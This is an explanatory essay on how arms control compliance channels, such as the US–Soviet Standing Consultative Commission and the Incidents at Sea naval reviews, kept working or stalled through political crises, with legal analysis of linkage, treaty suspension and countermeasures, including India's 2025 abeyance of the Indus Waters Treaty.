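# Keeping arms control compliance channels working through political crises

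## What compliance channels do and how a political crisis reaches them

A compliance channel is a standing body or routine through which the parties to an agreement raise and answer questions about whether each is complying with it. The best-known one is the Standing Consultative Commission in Geneva, which the United States and the Soviet Union created in 1972 to handle questions under the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and the SALT agreements on strategic arms. Other channels deal with US–Russian nuclear reductions, encounters at sea between American and Chinese ships and aircraft, and the rivers that India and Pakistan share. Some channels have kept meeting through invasions and diplomatic ruptures, while others stopped because one government tied them to an unrelated dispute. The line for reporting AI incidents that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026 will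 face the same pressures. A channel's insulation is the degree to which it keeps working when relations between its parties break down over something else.

### A question raised and answered

According to the CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976), each government sent a commissioner, a deputy and some advisers to Geneva at least twice a year, and either commissioner could ask for an extra session. The American side worked from instructions the president had approved. The proceedings were private, which US officials thought made the exchanges franker.

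One of the first questions the commissioners had to settle was when an old missile launcher would stop counting under the 1972 agreement on offensive weapons. The agreement let each side replace certain older launchers with launchers on modern submarines, so each needed to know what the other had to do to the old ones and what notice it had to give. The commissioners took this up in 1973 and by June 1974 had agreed on two sets of procedures for replacement, dismantling and notification, one for offensive arms and one for ABM systems. The two governments signed them in Moscow that July. The commissioners worked out these rules for compliance in the same private sessions where they discussed suspicions that one side was already breaking the agreement.

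Compliance channels differ from negotiations, which produce new obligations. A government that walks out of a negotiation loses only the deal it hoped for, but if it walks out of a compliance channel, both sides keep their existing obligations and can no longer easily ask about them. The distinction is not absolute, since the Geneva commission's charter also allowed it to consider proposals for further limits. Compliance channels also differ from leaders' hotlines, which carry urgent messages between heads of government in an emergency and are not meant for working through dismantling procedures.

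In a court, by contrast, a third party decides. The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960, which divides six rivers between India and Pakistan, adds this step. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Supplemental Award on the Competence of the Court* (2025), certain technical questions that the two governments cannot resolve can go to a neutral expert, who is an engineer, and any question can go to a panel of lawyers and engineers. The Geneva commission had no such panel above it, so a question stayed open if the two commissioners disagreed.

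### Linkage

Linkage means making progress or contact on one issue depend on the other side's conduct on another. It became declared American policy in the first weeks of Richard Nixon's presidency, when the practical question was whether and when to open talks with Moscow on strategic weapons. On 4 February 1969 Nixon sent identical letters to his secretaries of defense and state, one of which appears in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume I, Foundations of Foreign Policy*. He wrote that the previous administration had tried to shield agreements of mutual interest from conflicts elsewhere. He thought this might be sound for cultural or scientific exchanges but rejected it for the largest issues, because he believed that confrontation in one place and real cooperation in another "cannot long be sustained simultaneously".

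One argument for linkage is leverage. The Soviet leaders wanted arms talks, and Nixon wanted their help in Vietnam and the Middle East, so he meant to control the timing of the talks and keep open the option of not holding them. The other argument is that arms control pursued alone could make political conflict safer to carry on and so remove a reason to end it. Henry Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, told reporters two days after the letter that arms control could become a "safety valve" in this way. He also said that political relations had led to many dangerous incidents over the previous twenty years, and that it was hard to think of one caused by the balance of arms. Nixon's own examples were Hungary, where disarmament talks followed the Soviet invasion within nine months, and Czechoslovakia. When the Soviet ambassador came to inform President Johnson of the invasion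 of Czechoslovakia, he got his appointment quickly because Johnson thought he had come to set the date of a summit.

It is harder to tell how strict the policy was, because Nixon's statements about it are not obviously consistent. On 19 February he told congressional leaders that progress on one front was not "a condition" of progress on the other. Nine days later he told Charles de Gaulle much the same, but he also said that he opposed an arms agreement without political progress because it would create a kind of euphoria.

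Critics of linkage argue that it gives leverage only if the other side wants the withheld thing more than the side withholding it does, and the Soviet Union kept intervening in Africa through the 1970s while arms talks continued. In 1978 Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, wanted to delay the second round of SALT over Soviet involvement in the war between Ethiopia and Somalia. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, preferred to accept that the two powers would compete in such places and to keep arms control separate. Brzezinski later held that Washington had used linkage too little. The historical record is not enough to settle their disagreement, because we cannot know how the decade would have gone under the other policy. Critics also object that an administration that practises linkage cannot stop others from using it. In 1974 Congress tied Soviet trade privileges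 to Jewish emigration, against Kissinger's wishes, and the Soviet government found the terms unacceptable.

It is less clear that the 1969 argument applies to compliance channels. That argument was about whether to begin negotiating, before the Geneva commission existed. Closing a channel under an agreement already in force is worse for the government that does it, because it gives up its own chance to ask questions. The safety-valve argument is also somewhat weaker here, since a private meeting about dismantled launchers is unlikely to create euphoria. A defender of linkage could fairly reply that if routine meetings continue the month after an invasion, the invader will conclude that the consequences will be small.

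### Four outcomes

When a crisis breaks, a channel can end up in one of four conditions:

- It met and worked. The session took place and produced something, such as an answer both sides accepted or an agreed procedure.
- It met but was empty. The session took place and settled nothing, because instructions from the capitals left no room to.
- It was postponed. The session missed its date, but the parties fixed another.
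- It froze. Scheduled meetings or exchanges stopped, with no agreed date for resuming.

The first two are difficult to tell apart from outside, since the proceedings are usually private. Signed documents like those of July 1974 are good evidence that a body was working, but their absence is weak evidence that it was not, because a commissioner can clear up a suspicion with an explanation that nobody publishes. A session can also be substantive and still end without agreement, since two delegations with room to negotiate may disagree. A postponement can become an unannounced freeze if the new date also passes without a meeting.

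Notifications are routine messages that an agreement requires, such as notice of a missile launch. They don't require a meeting, so they may well continue after the meetings have stopped.

### How a crisis gets in

A political crisis reaches a compliance channel most directly when a president or minister orders the delegation to stay home, usually within days of the event that set off the crisis. A later order can reverse the decision. Refusing to travel, or denying visas to the other side's delegation, has the same effect but commits the government to less, because it can present the refusal as an administrative problem.

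A channel can also lose its venue. Adversaries often meet in a third country. If one side stops regarding the host as neutral, or sanctions make it hard for officials to fly there, the two sides must agree on another location before they can meet. A government that would rather not meet can delay that agreement.

Under restrictive instructions, the meeting still goes ahead, but the session is empty because delegates only read out statements and go home. Of all the routes by which a political crisis reaches a compliance channel, this one leaves the fewest traces.

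The last route is to suspend the agreement that the channel serves, as Russia did with the New START treaty in 2023. India did something similar in 2025, and the Permanent Court of Arbitration's award gives the sequence. On 22 April gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. On 23 April India's foreign secretary announced that the Indus Waters Treaty would be "held in abeyance" until Pakistan credibly and irrevocably gave up its support for cross-border terrorism. Pakistan denies any link to the attack. The condition has nothing to do with water, so this is close to a pure case of linkage. But in the formal letter of 24 April, an Indian official also cited population change, the need for clean energy and breaches of the treaty itself, which sound more like grounds in treaty law.

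### Whether a quarrel excuses staying away

A government needs a legal excuse for cancelling or freezing talks only if it has a legal duty to attend them. Where two governments talk by invitation or under a loose political understanding, cancelling is what lawyers call retorsion, conduct that is unfriendly but breaks no obligation. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafts and codifies international law, gives limits on "normal diplomatic relations or other contacts" as an example in its commentary on the Articles on State Responsibility (2001).

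Where a treaty does require the meetings, the starting point is the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The United States has signed but not ratified it, though American officials accept much of it as customary law. The official British text, FCDO (1980), treats breach (Article 60) separately from the severance of diplomatic relations (Article 63). Under Article 60, if one party to a bilateral treaty commits a material breach, the other may invoke it as a ground for ending the treaty or suspending it in whole or in part. A material breach means repudiating the treaty or violating a provision essential to its object or purpose. An invasion or a tariff therefore does not qualify unless it also violates the arms agreement. A government invoking a breach must also notify the other party and, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months for objections, much longer than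 most cancellations take.

Article 63 covers the extreme case, in which two states break off diplomatic relations. Their treaty obligations continue, except to the extent that diplomatic relations are indispensable for applying the treaty. A commission could try to invoke that exception, since its members may write to each other through embassies between sessions. But two delegations can meet in a third country without having embassies in each other's capitals, so the exception looks narrow.

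On 31 August 2026 the court of arbitration in the Indus case unanimously rejected several excuses of this sort. *Blow to India as Hague Court keeps Indus Waters Treaty fully alive* (Daily Pakistan) reports that the judges found no established meaning in treaty law for "abeyance", India's term for its action. They treated it as an attempt to suspend or terminate the treaty. According to *India must uphold Indus Waters Treaty, international court rules* (The Indian Express), the grounds they rejected included sovereignty, terrorism, Pakistan's alleged material breach, demographic and technological change, and armed conflict. The court also held that India's continuing duties extend to dispute settlement. India regards the court as illegally constituted and has never taken part in its proceedings. *India remains bound by and must observe Indus Waters Treaty with Pakistan* (Latif 2026) reports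 the foreign ministry's response that the abeyance remains in force and that the court's pronouncements will have no effect on India's projects.

Countermeasures are the excuse that comes closest to making linkage lawful. If one state commits an internationally wrongful act, the injured state may temporarily stop performing one of its own obligations to bring the other back into compliance. The International Law Commission did not require that obligation to concern the same subject as the wrongful act, though it thought a countermeasure involving a closely related subject was more likely to be proportionate. A government could therefore, in principle, suspend a duty under an arms treaty in response to an illegal act unrelated to arms control.

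The conditions for countermeasures are demanding, however. The other side's conduct must actually have been illegal, and a government that misjudges this acts at its own risk. It must first demand compliance and offer to negotiate, and it should choose a measure that it can reverse. A government can resume meetings after a freeze, but it cannot give warning of last month's missile launch; the commentary notes that notice of an activity is worthless once the activity has taken place. The right also belongs to the injured state. When one party to an arms treaty invades a third country, the other party is usually not the victim, and the Commission called countermeasures by states in that position controversial and the practice "embryonic".

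Article 50(2)(a) also requires a state taking countermeasures to keep fulfilling its obligations "under any dispute settlement procedure applicable between it and the responsible State". This is meant to stop a state from suspending the procedure that could test whether its own conduct is lawful. The Commission relied partly on a 1972 International Court of Justice judgment in an earlier case between India and Pakistan, which held that a unilateral suspension could not by itself disable the clauses giving a court jurisdiction. The Indus arbitrators ruled similarly in June 2025 that the abeyance did not affect their competence, according to Dawn's *The Hague court delivers major blow to India’s IWT suspension* (2025).

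It is arguable whether a consultative commission counts as such a procedure. One argument that it does is that the Commission wrote that this part of Article 50 concerns "the maintenance of channels of communication", including machinery for resolving disputes. The United Nations Charter also lists negotiation among the peaceful means of settling disputes, and under its own charter the Geneva commission was to consider compliance questions and reconcile misunderstandings. However, the cases behind the rule are about courts and other bodies that can make decisions, while a consultative commission can only record what both governments accept. The claim is probably strongest where the parties must talk before they can go to an expert or a tribunal, and weaker for an arms control body whose disputes can go to neither.

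A second difficulty may be more serious for linkage. The commentary limits the rule to procedures related to the dispute in question. Suppose one state unlawfully seizes another's ship, and the second state responds by boycotting their arms control commission. The commission has no authority over ships, so on a plain reading the rule does not protect it. But the commentary also counts the legitimacy of the countermeasure as part of the dispute, and the commission exists to discuss questions like whether a boycott violates the arms treaty. On that reading, the boycott itself brings the commission under the rule. This argument seems sound enough to make in a diplomatic note, but relying on it would be rash.

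Even if this argument succeeded, it would secure only attendance. A delegation can fulfil a duty to meet while following instructions to agree to nothing, so the law is more useful against a refusal to meet than against a meeting that achieves nothing. Governments that want a firmer rule can write one into their treaty, because under Article 55 a special rule displaces the general ones. The International Law Commission accepted that if a treaty forbids suspending an obligation in any circumstances, a state cannot suspend it as a countermeasure. Two governments could therefore use a one-sentence clause to protect their commission's meetings and notifications from countermeasures.

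## The US–Soviet Standing Consultative Commission after the invasion of Afghanistan, 1979–1986

Article XIII of the ABM Treaty, which created the Standing Consultative Commission, had no clause requiring it to keep meeting during political crises. The commission nevertheless continued to meet in Geneva after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and it probably met twice a year until at least 1986. How much it accomplished is less clear.

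### The commission in September 1979

Three months before the invasion, Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner, and Sidney Graybeal, who had held the post until 1976, explained the commission to senators in a closed hearing. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), Article XIII gave it seven tasks. It was to consider compliance questions, including ambiguous situations, and pass on any information that either side volunteered. It was also to consider accidental interference with the satellites and other equipment the two sides used to monitor each other, and changes in the strategic situation that affected the treaty. It had to agree on procedures for dismantling ABM systems, and it could consider amendments and proposals for further limits on strategic arms. Carter and Brezhnev had signed the SALT II treaty in June, and the Senate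 was still considering it. That treaty would have added an agreed database of weapons and notifications of dismantling at least twice a year.

Each side had a commissioner, a deputy, an executive secretary and as many advisers as its government chose to send. Regular sessions were usually in spring and autumn, and the two missions in Geneva took turns as host. The Soviet delegates had very little freedom. Everard, in *Standing Consultative Commission on Arms Limitation*, a chapter of a 1992 doctoral thesis, says that they arrived with their positions already written and sent each American argument back to an interagency group in Moscow for a reply. They also paid attention to procedure. When Graybeal could not get his usual room and asked them to host twice in a row, they suspected a manoeuvre, because the guest normally spoke first.

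Paragraph 8 of the commission's regulations required it to meet in private and allowed it to publish its proceedings only with the express consent of both commissioners. Graybeal said that privacy let the two sides clear up an ambiguous situation without outsiders concluding at once that the agreements were "coming unglued". But he also told the senators that the rule's negotiators had made clear it gave neither commissioner a veto if the US government decided that publication was in its interest.

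The press learned little more than when sessions opened and closed and where meetings took place. The evidence for the following years is therefore patchy, and some of it consists of simple counts.

### The decisions of 2 January 1980

President Carter's National Security Council met on 2 January 1980 to choose its response to the invasion. *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski)* lists 26 decisions, seven of which dealt with the SALT II treaty, negotiations or meetings.

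| Contact with the Soviet Union | Decision |
|---|---|
| SALT II treaty | Leave on the Senate calendar, seek no vote |
| Chemical and radiological weapons talks | Pursue, as in the US interest |
| Nuclear test ban talks | Continue at a slow pace |
| Talks on force reductions in Europe | Await a Soviet reply |
| Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe | Proceed |
| Indian Ocean talks | Leave moribund |
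| Conventional arms talks | Postpone the following week's meeting of delegation heads |
| Joint committees on agriculture and health | Cancel the January and February meetings |
| Commercial committee, business and civil aviation talks | Postpone |
| Consular review and general exchange talks | Do not resume |
| Any meeting at Assistant Secretary level or above | Review case by case, presume cancelled |

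Most of the other decisions were penalties or publicity. Carter recalled his ambassador from Moscow, suspended preparations for two new consulates, tightened export controls, cut Soviet fishing allocations and limited Aeroflot to two flights a week. The State Department was to reduce the number of Soviet diplomats in the United States and to refuse or delay visas for official visits, again case by case. Washington would also step up its broadcasts, press its allies not to lend to Moscow and raise the invasion at the United Nations. The administration postponed a decision on the Moscow Olympics.

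The list does not mention the Geneva commission, and two of the decisions could have applied to it with opposite results. Under one, officials were to say, if asked, that other bilateral arms control negotiations should proceed. The commission was not exactly a negotiation, but it fit better with them than with health or agriculture. The other was the presumption against senior meetings, which someone could have argued applied to Buchheim because he held the rank of ambassador.

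Meeting in Switzerland may have helped the Commission keep working. Of the meetings Carter was cancelling or postponing, all those for which Brzezinski gave a location were to be held in the Soviet Union or Washington. The new obstacles to visas and official travel applied to such visits and did not affect the two delegations in Switzerland.

### The two sessions of 1980

The commission met that spring. In his thesis, *Arms Control Discourse*, Everard records that the session suspended work on procedures for carrying out SALT II because of the invasion and the Senate's failure to ratify the treaty. These reasons are difficult to separate. Because SALT II was not in force, the commissioners had a practical reason to stop drafting its procedures even if nobody wished to punish Moscow. Everard's account of the suspension does not mention the commission's older business under the ABM Treaty and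 the 1972 agreement on offensive weapons. The crisis therefore seems to have removed one item from the agenda without preventing the meeting.

The evidence for a second session in 1980 is a passing remark in March 1981 by Alexander Haig, Reagan's secretary of state, who mentioned a date that the two sides had tentatively set "at last fall's session". American papers from the Carter years give limited help in dating the session because "SCC" in them usually means the Special Coordination Committee, a White House body with the same initials.

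By that autumn other contacts had become scarce. The State Department's *Summary Memorandum of Conversation* for 25 September 1980 records Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, complaining to Secretary of State Edmund Muskie that economic relations were virtually broken off and that contacts at various levels had withered away. Yet at the same meeting, nine months after the invasion, the two men agreed to open talks on nuclear arms in Geneva in mid-October.

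### The postponement of 1981

The only well-documented delay had little to do with Afghanistan. The next session was due on 25 March 1981, nine weeks after Reagan took office, and his administration had not decided whether to keep observing the SALT agreements. *SALT (Strategic Arms Limitation Talks)*, a folder of White House files at the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library, contains papers setting out both sides of the argument that followed.

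Haig wrote to Reagan on 9 March proposing to postpone the session until 27 May. He thought it made no sense to attend the first formal US–Soviet meeting on SALT without a considered position, and he wanted time to review the 1972 agreements and the Soviet record under them. He also wanted Washington to announce the new date at once and to stress that the delay had no policy significance.

Two members of the National Security Council staff, Robert Schweitzer and Sven Kraemer, objected to the proposed postponement the next day. They reported that the arms control agency, the Joint Chiefs, senior Pentagon civilians and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger had serious objections too, although Haig had described Weinberger as comfortable with the plan. They expected Congress and the allies to see a postponement as a retreat from arms control just as the administration was asking for a much larger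 defence budget. They also expected Moscow to gain a propaganda advantage, possibly while it was moving against Poland. And it was late to call the meeting off, since one senior delegate was already in Geneva.

In their last argument, they treated linkage as a reason to attend the meeting. They wanted the American delegation to go and, on the final day, read out two or three sentences of concern about Soviet compliance and about Soviet conduct in places such as Afghanistan and El Salvador. This would have kept the commission in session, but it would also have brought in disputes that the commission had no power to discuss. Everard quotes Buchheim and the political scientist Dan Caldwell, who counted the commission's habit of staying out of such matters among the reasons for its success.

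Richard Allen, the national security adviser, passed the objections to Reagan on 17 March but, after talking to Haig, "regrettably" recommended the postponement. The session opened on the new date. Indecision in Washington had delayed it by nine weeks, which makes this a plain postponement among the four outcomes described earlier.

The session went badly, but the Americans did learn the Soviet legal position. Bradsher (1981) reported in the Washington Star article *Soviet Arms Control View Frustrates U.S. Officials* that the Americans had chosen, after some infighting, to sharpen old questions rather than accuse the Soviet side of violations. They concentrated on the ABM Treaty because it had no expiry date and its legal standing was not in doubt. In the formal meeting, the Soviet delegates bluntly denied any violation and would not explain further. In private, however, they pointed out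 that loopholes in the treaty's wording allowed practices that its spirit was supposed to bar, an answer that did not satisfy Washington.

The United States raised its wider accusations against the Soviet Union outside the commission, and they stayed off its agenda. On 5 June, while the session was under way, the American chargé d'affaires in Moscow complained to a deputy foreign minister, Georgy Korniyenko, about a suspicious anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, reports of chemical weapons in Afghanistan and radioactive leakage from Soviet nuclear tests. Korniyenko dismissed them as "contrived". The State Department told its NATO allies that these concerns were additional to the SALT questions before the commission.

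### Counting the sessions through 1983 and 1984

Relations then became much worse. A Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983, and in November the Soviet delegation walked out of the Geneva talks on intermediate-range missiles. Everard gives no dates for the commission's sessions between 1983 and 1985, so the argument that it kept meeting through both events relies mainly on arithmetic.

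The CIA's *US/USSR Standing Consultative Commission* (1974) contains minutes from the third session, in June 1974. Buchheim told the senators that the 16th had opened on 21 August 1979, and the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Soviets Open Special SALT Meeting* describes a special session in July 1986 as the 31st. That makes 15 further sessions in just under seven years, or about 2.2 a year. This average does not rule out a long gap, since the commission could have met more often in other years.

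Everard's totals fit the session numbers given by Buchheim and the newspaper if the two governments numbered all sessions in a single series. For 1973 to 1986, Everard counts 28 regular sessions, two special sessions and two reviews of the ABM Treaty, in 1977 and 1982. Two regular sessions a year from 1973 to the autumn of 1979 make 14. Adding the 1977 review and the early special session on compliance that Graybeal mentioned gives 16, the number Buchheim reported. Another 13 regular sessions from the spring of 1980 to the spring of 1986, the 1982 review and the special session of July 1986 would bring the total to 31, the number the newspaper reported. A regular session in September 1986 would bring it to Everard's total of 32.

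The fit is good enough to make a freeze unlikely. If the commission had stopped for a year after the airliner or the walkout, it would have lost two sessions, and it is hard to see how the series could then have reached 31 by July 1986. But Everard's 28 is exactly two for each of 14 years, so he may have assumed two sessions a year instead of counting them. He also calls the session of May 1981 the 18th, which would leave room for only one session in 1980. Haig's remark suggests that there were two, so Everard's session numbers for the early 1980s are probably one too low. A delay of a few weeks, like the one in 1981, would also not show up in the count.

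The Soviet government refused one meeting in this period, a special session that the Reagan administration requested in 1983 to discuss a large radar under construction at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The administration believed the radar violated the ABM Treaty. In the 1970s, by Graybeal's account, Moscow had agreed to an American request for a special session without serious difficulty. After the 1983 refusal, the Americans could still raise the radar at a regular session, but they had to wait for one.

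### Whether it still settled anything

Reagan administration officials attacked the commission. In 1985 Weinberger called it "a diplomatic carpet under which Soviet violations have been continuously swept". *Arms Treaty Foes Distort Soviet Record*, a December 1986 opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times by a former employee of the arms control agency, claimed that the commission had stopped resolving anything under Reagan and blamed Weinberger. It said he had ordered General Richard Ellis, the American commissioner, to use the commission solely to accuse the Soviets and had forbidden him to explore questionable practices with them.

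Meanwhile the accusations had become public. The administration's 1984 report to Congress covered seven issues of Soviet compliance, and the 1985 report added six more. According to Everard, Washington also reopened questions the commission had already settled and reclassified "possible" violations as definite ones. This undercut the main benefit Graybeal had claimed for privacy, because a Soviet delegate has less reason to explain an ambiguous radar in confidence after Washington has publicly called it a violation.

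How far the commission declined depends on how well it had worked before. According to the opinion piece, the two sides satisfactorily resolved all 14 questions raised in its first seven years, eight by the United States and six by the Soviet Union. That is probably too generous, because Bradsher reported that Buchheim himself had said in April 1981 that earlier discussion of the ABM questions never produced a clear result about Soviet adherence.

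Even the questions that the commission resolved could take years. The Americans asked in June 1973 about new Soviet silos that looked as if they might hold missiles, and did not accept until 1977 that these were launch control centres. Everard counts eight routine sessions in that time. Senator Gordon Humphrey, a critic of SALT, complained that the resolution "amounted to nothing more than accepting the Soviet position". Everard replies that the Soviet position was correct, since the agreements did not restrict launch control silos. Given that delay, a question that stayed open for three or four years in the 1980s was not in itself a sign that the commission had broken down.

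The dispute over the SS-25, a missile the Soviet Union first tested in February 1983, shows more clearly what had changed. SALT II had not entered into force, but each side had promised to observe it as long as the other did, and the commission took up questions about it. The treaty allowed each side one new type of light intercontinental missile. A missile counted as new if it differed from existing ones by more than five percent in length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight (the weight of the warheads and of the mechanisms that aim and release them). Moscow had already used its allowance on another missile, so it described the SS-25 as a modernised version of the old SS-13. Washington estimated that the SS-25's throw-weight was about 90 percent greater than the SS-13's.

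A Soviet official later answered that the Americans had compared different things by including an instrument package that the SS-25 carried only in tests and leaving out the SS-13's guidance device and its equipment for getting past missile defences. Secretary of State George Shultz conceded on television that there were questions about whether, in a purely technical sense, the missile fitted the treaty's language. The commission had been set up to deal with this sort of problem. Its charter provided for voluntary exchanges of information, and the weights of a few components might have settled or at least narrowed the dispute.

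According to Gloria Duffy, who studied arms control compliance at Stanford and whom Everard quotes at length, nothing like this happened. The commission discussed the SS-25 without making progress. The Americans apparently did no more than accuse the Soviet side of a violation and insist that it end the programme, and the Soviet delegates did not supply the figures that could have supported their own case. The word "apparently" is Duffy's, and it is important because she was reconstructing private meetings. But her description agrees with the former arms control official's account of Ellis's orders, and it adds that the Soviet side was unhelpful too.

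Other disputes were harder to settle through frank discussion. SALT II banned encrypting missile test signals when this impeded verification, and the Americans charged that Soviet encryption did so. The Soviet side asked which signals the Americans needed to read. An honest answer would have shown Soviet engineers how the United States monitored their tests and what to hide in future. Graybeal had said in 1979 that the commission could deal with sensitive issues without exposing intelligence sources, citing an air defence radar as an example. It could not do so with encryption, and it is not clear that better relations would have helped.

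The timing also suggests that the published reports were not solely to blame. In September 1982, more than a year before the first of them, the Americans asserted that the Soviet Union had secretly deployed SS-16 missiles at Plesetsk. The Soviet delegates denied it and added that no clause of SALT II applied to those missiles. The session deadlocked and went into recess. The blunt denials of 1981 also predated the reports. Publication more likely hardened a stalemate that restrictive instructions had already produced.

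Graybeal and Buchheim testified before these events, so their testimony does not answer the charge that the commission had become useless. Buchheim's later work with Caldwell comes closer. They argued that when the commission was ineffective, the trouble lay at a higher level of policymaking. Duffy similarly held that its mandate was broad and that the two governments had chosen to use only a small part of it. *SCC*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, likewise says that the commission could not succeed unless the leaders of both countries wanted a solution. These arguments are a persuasive defence of the institution, but accepting them means conceding most of what the critics said about its results, because a channel that can work only when both governments want a solution will not settle much during a crisis in their relations.

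The commission's sessions from 1982 to 1985 appear to have achieved little on the contested accusations, though some routine work continued. Everard states that the commission signed no agreements in Reagan's first term, whereas in the 1970s it had produced dismantling procedures and two protocols. His statement covers only the period to January 1985, so it cannot confirm the claim that resolution had ceased altogether by the end of 1986. The commission did convene the five-yearly review of the ABM Treaty in December 1982, three months after the deadlock over Plesetsk, and Everard adds that both sides regarded the commission as very successful at technical bookkeeping.

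### The special session of July 1986

In May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States no longer considered itself bound by the limits in SALT II, citing Soviet violations. The Soviet government asked for a special session of the commission. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Generals Lead Talks on Future of SALT Treaty*, the Soviet government did not want to wait until the regular September session to find out whether Washington meant to formally renounce the treaty.

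The Pentagon opposed accepting because Moscow had refused the American request over the Krasnoyarsk radar three years earlier, but Reagan overruled it. He was under pressure at home and from NATO allies over his threat to abandon SALT II, and the two governments were manoeuvring towards another summit. Ellis and General Vladimir Medvedev of the Soviet General Staff met in Geneva that July under a complete news blackout.

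Neither delegation expected to reach agreement. The Americans planned to go through their whole file of alleged violations again, under the ABM Treaty as well as SALT II. The session was unlikely to settle any disputes, but the Soviet request was a reasonable use of the channel, since a government needs to know what a president intends to do after he disowns a treaty limit. Whatever answer Medvedev received in July, Reagan carried out his threat on the day after Thanksgiving and abandoned SALT II.

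## The US–Soviet and US–Russian navy talks on incidents at sea

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 gave the American and Soviet navies their own compliance channel. Naval officers ran it, and its annual review alternated between Moscow and Washington. The review went ahead in Moscow less than five months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The 1985 review was not held on schedule because of a quarrel over the social programme, and the reviews lapsed for more than a year after Russia seized Crimea in 2014.

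### The rules and the annual review

In the late 1960s, American and Soviet ships sometimes bumped each other, and ships and aircraft on both sides made threatening movements. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) records that the United States proposed talks in March 1968 and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. According to Smith's *Incidents-At-Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, naval staffs then negotiated the agreement in only two nine-day sessions. John Warner, the US secretary of the navy, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed it on 25 May 1972, at the Moscow summit that also produced the ABM Treaty.

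The agreement does not limit the number of ships or weapons. It tells commanders how to behave when they meet on the high seas:

- Ships must take steps to avoid collision, stay out of the other navy's formations and avoid manoeuvring where traffic is heavy.
- A ship watching the other side must keep far enough away not to embarrass or endanger the ships it is watching.
- Ships may not simulate attacks on the other side's ships, launch objects towards them or light up their bridges.
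- Pilots may not simulate attacks, perform aerobatics over ships or drop hazardous objects near them.

A protocol of 1973 extended the ban on simulated attacks to nonmilitary ships.

Under the US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, ships manoeuvring near each other use international signals. Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of planned actions that could endanger ships or aircraft. If an incident happens, the complaint goes through the naval attachés, who are naval officers posted to each country's embassy in the other's capital. The annual review looks at how both sides have carried out the agreement. FAS's *Incidents at Sea Agreements* lists the agreement beside the 1998 US–China agreement on maritime safety, which also provides for consultations.

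### The Moscow review of May 1980

In *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, David Winkler (2022), a naval historian who has written a book on these incidents, describes how the Pentagon nearly postponed the first review after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. That spring, the landing ship USS Harlan County went to the Barents Sea to observe Soviet anti-submarine exercises. The United States counted six Soviet violations between 11 and 18 April, and navy officials in Washington protested to the Soviet naval attaché, Rear Admiral Sakulkin. Two more incidents followed, on 20 and 26 April.

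The review was due to open in Moscow on 12 May, but Admiral Thomas Hayward, the head of the US Navy, considered postponing it. Civilian officials at the Pentagon had already thought about delaying it because of Afghanistan, or moving it to a neutral city such as Vienna. On 29 April Vice Admiral S. R. Foley recommended that the officials approve a ninety-day delay if Hayward wanted one.

M. J. Cifrino, a legal adviser, objected that the Soviet government might treat a postponement as a breach and say the two sides had to renegotiate the agreement. He also pointed out that the review was the place to seek redress for violations, so the Harlan County incidents were a reason to attend. He won the argument, and two weeks later the American delegation was in Moscow discussing the incidents.

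This is a fairly rare case in which a legal duty to meet seems to have changed a decision. The review also took place in Moscow, not in a neutral venue like the Geneva commission's, so a neutral venue may be useful but was not essential.

The Americans showed their disapproval of the invasion of Afghanistan by cutting the meeting from ten days to five and dropping the usual goodwill tour. Winkler reports that the Soviet officers were annoyed and kept pointing out that it was not the Soviet Navy that had invaded.

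### The reduced format, 1981–1984

The Reagan administration kept these restrictions. In a memorandum of 17 April 1981, held in the Reagan Library's *Navy* folder, the State Department told Richard Allen, the national security adviser, that the Pentagon wanted to invite the Soviet navy to Washington in mid-May. The department noted that the reviews had taken place every year "without fail", whatever the state of relations.

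Four days later Chris Shoemaker of the National Security Council staff sent Allen the views of Dennis Blair, who had attended one of the sessions. Blair called the talks the "single standing channel" between the two navies and said it would be a mistake to cancel them. He thought the Soviets valued them more than the Americans did, as "a membership badge in the superpower navy club". The reply drafted for Allen was to go ahead with the talks.

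Only a month earlier, Allen had recommended postponing the Geneva commission. The navy review was probably easier to approve because a government can complain about a destroyer coming too close without having a policy on strategic arms.

By 1981 the hospitality at the talks was modest. Winkler records that the Soviet delegation had toured New York and Newport in 1979, but in 1981 it visited the Smithsonian and a home and garden store in Virginia. In 1982 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger forbade the American delegation to travel overnight outside Moscow. Winkler still describes the talks of 1981, 1982 and 1983 as cordial.

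There is also some evidence that the talks were useful. Three weeks after the 1983 review, Navy Secretary John Lehman told reporters that when Soviet harassment began to form a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next annual meeting "and those practices stopped". He said the Soviet side had complained in turn about how American aircraft joined up with Soviet bombers approaching US exercises, and the Americans had changed their procedures. Lehman had an interest in presenting the talks as a success, but his account included a change that his own side had made at Soviet request.

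The 1983 review almost certainly came before the Korean airliner was shot down that September, since the other reviews from these years with known dates were held in May. The 1984 review was therefore the first test of whether the talks would continue after the shootdown. The evidence that it took place is indirect. *Soviets Skip Annual Talks With U.S. on Safety at Sea*, a United Press International report in the Los Angeles Times in June 1985, described that year's meeting as the first not held on schedule, which implies that the 1984 review went ahead. The report gets the month of the 1972 signing wrong, so it is not fully reliable, but a missed review so soon after the shootdown would have been hard to overlook.

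### The Nicholson killing and the 1985 review

On 24 March 1985 a Soviet sentry shot and killed Major Arthur Nicholson, an American army officer, in East Germany. Senior officers from both countries held an unannounced meeting on 12 April, reportedly to discuss the killing and how to prevent another (Los Angeles Times, *The World*, 1985). The Soviet government did not apologise or compensate Nicholson's family.

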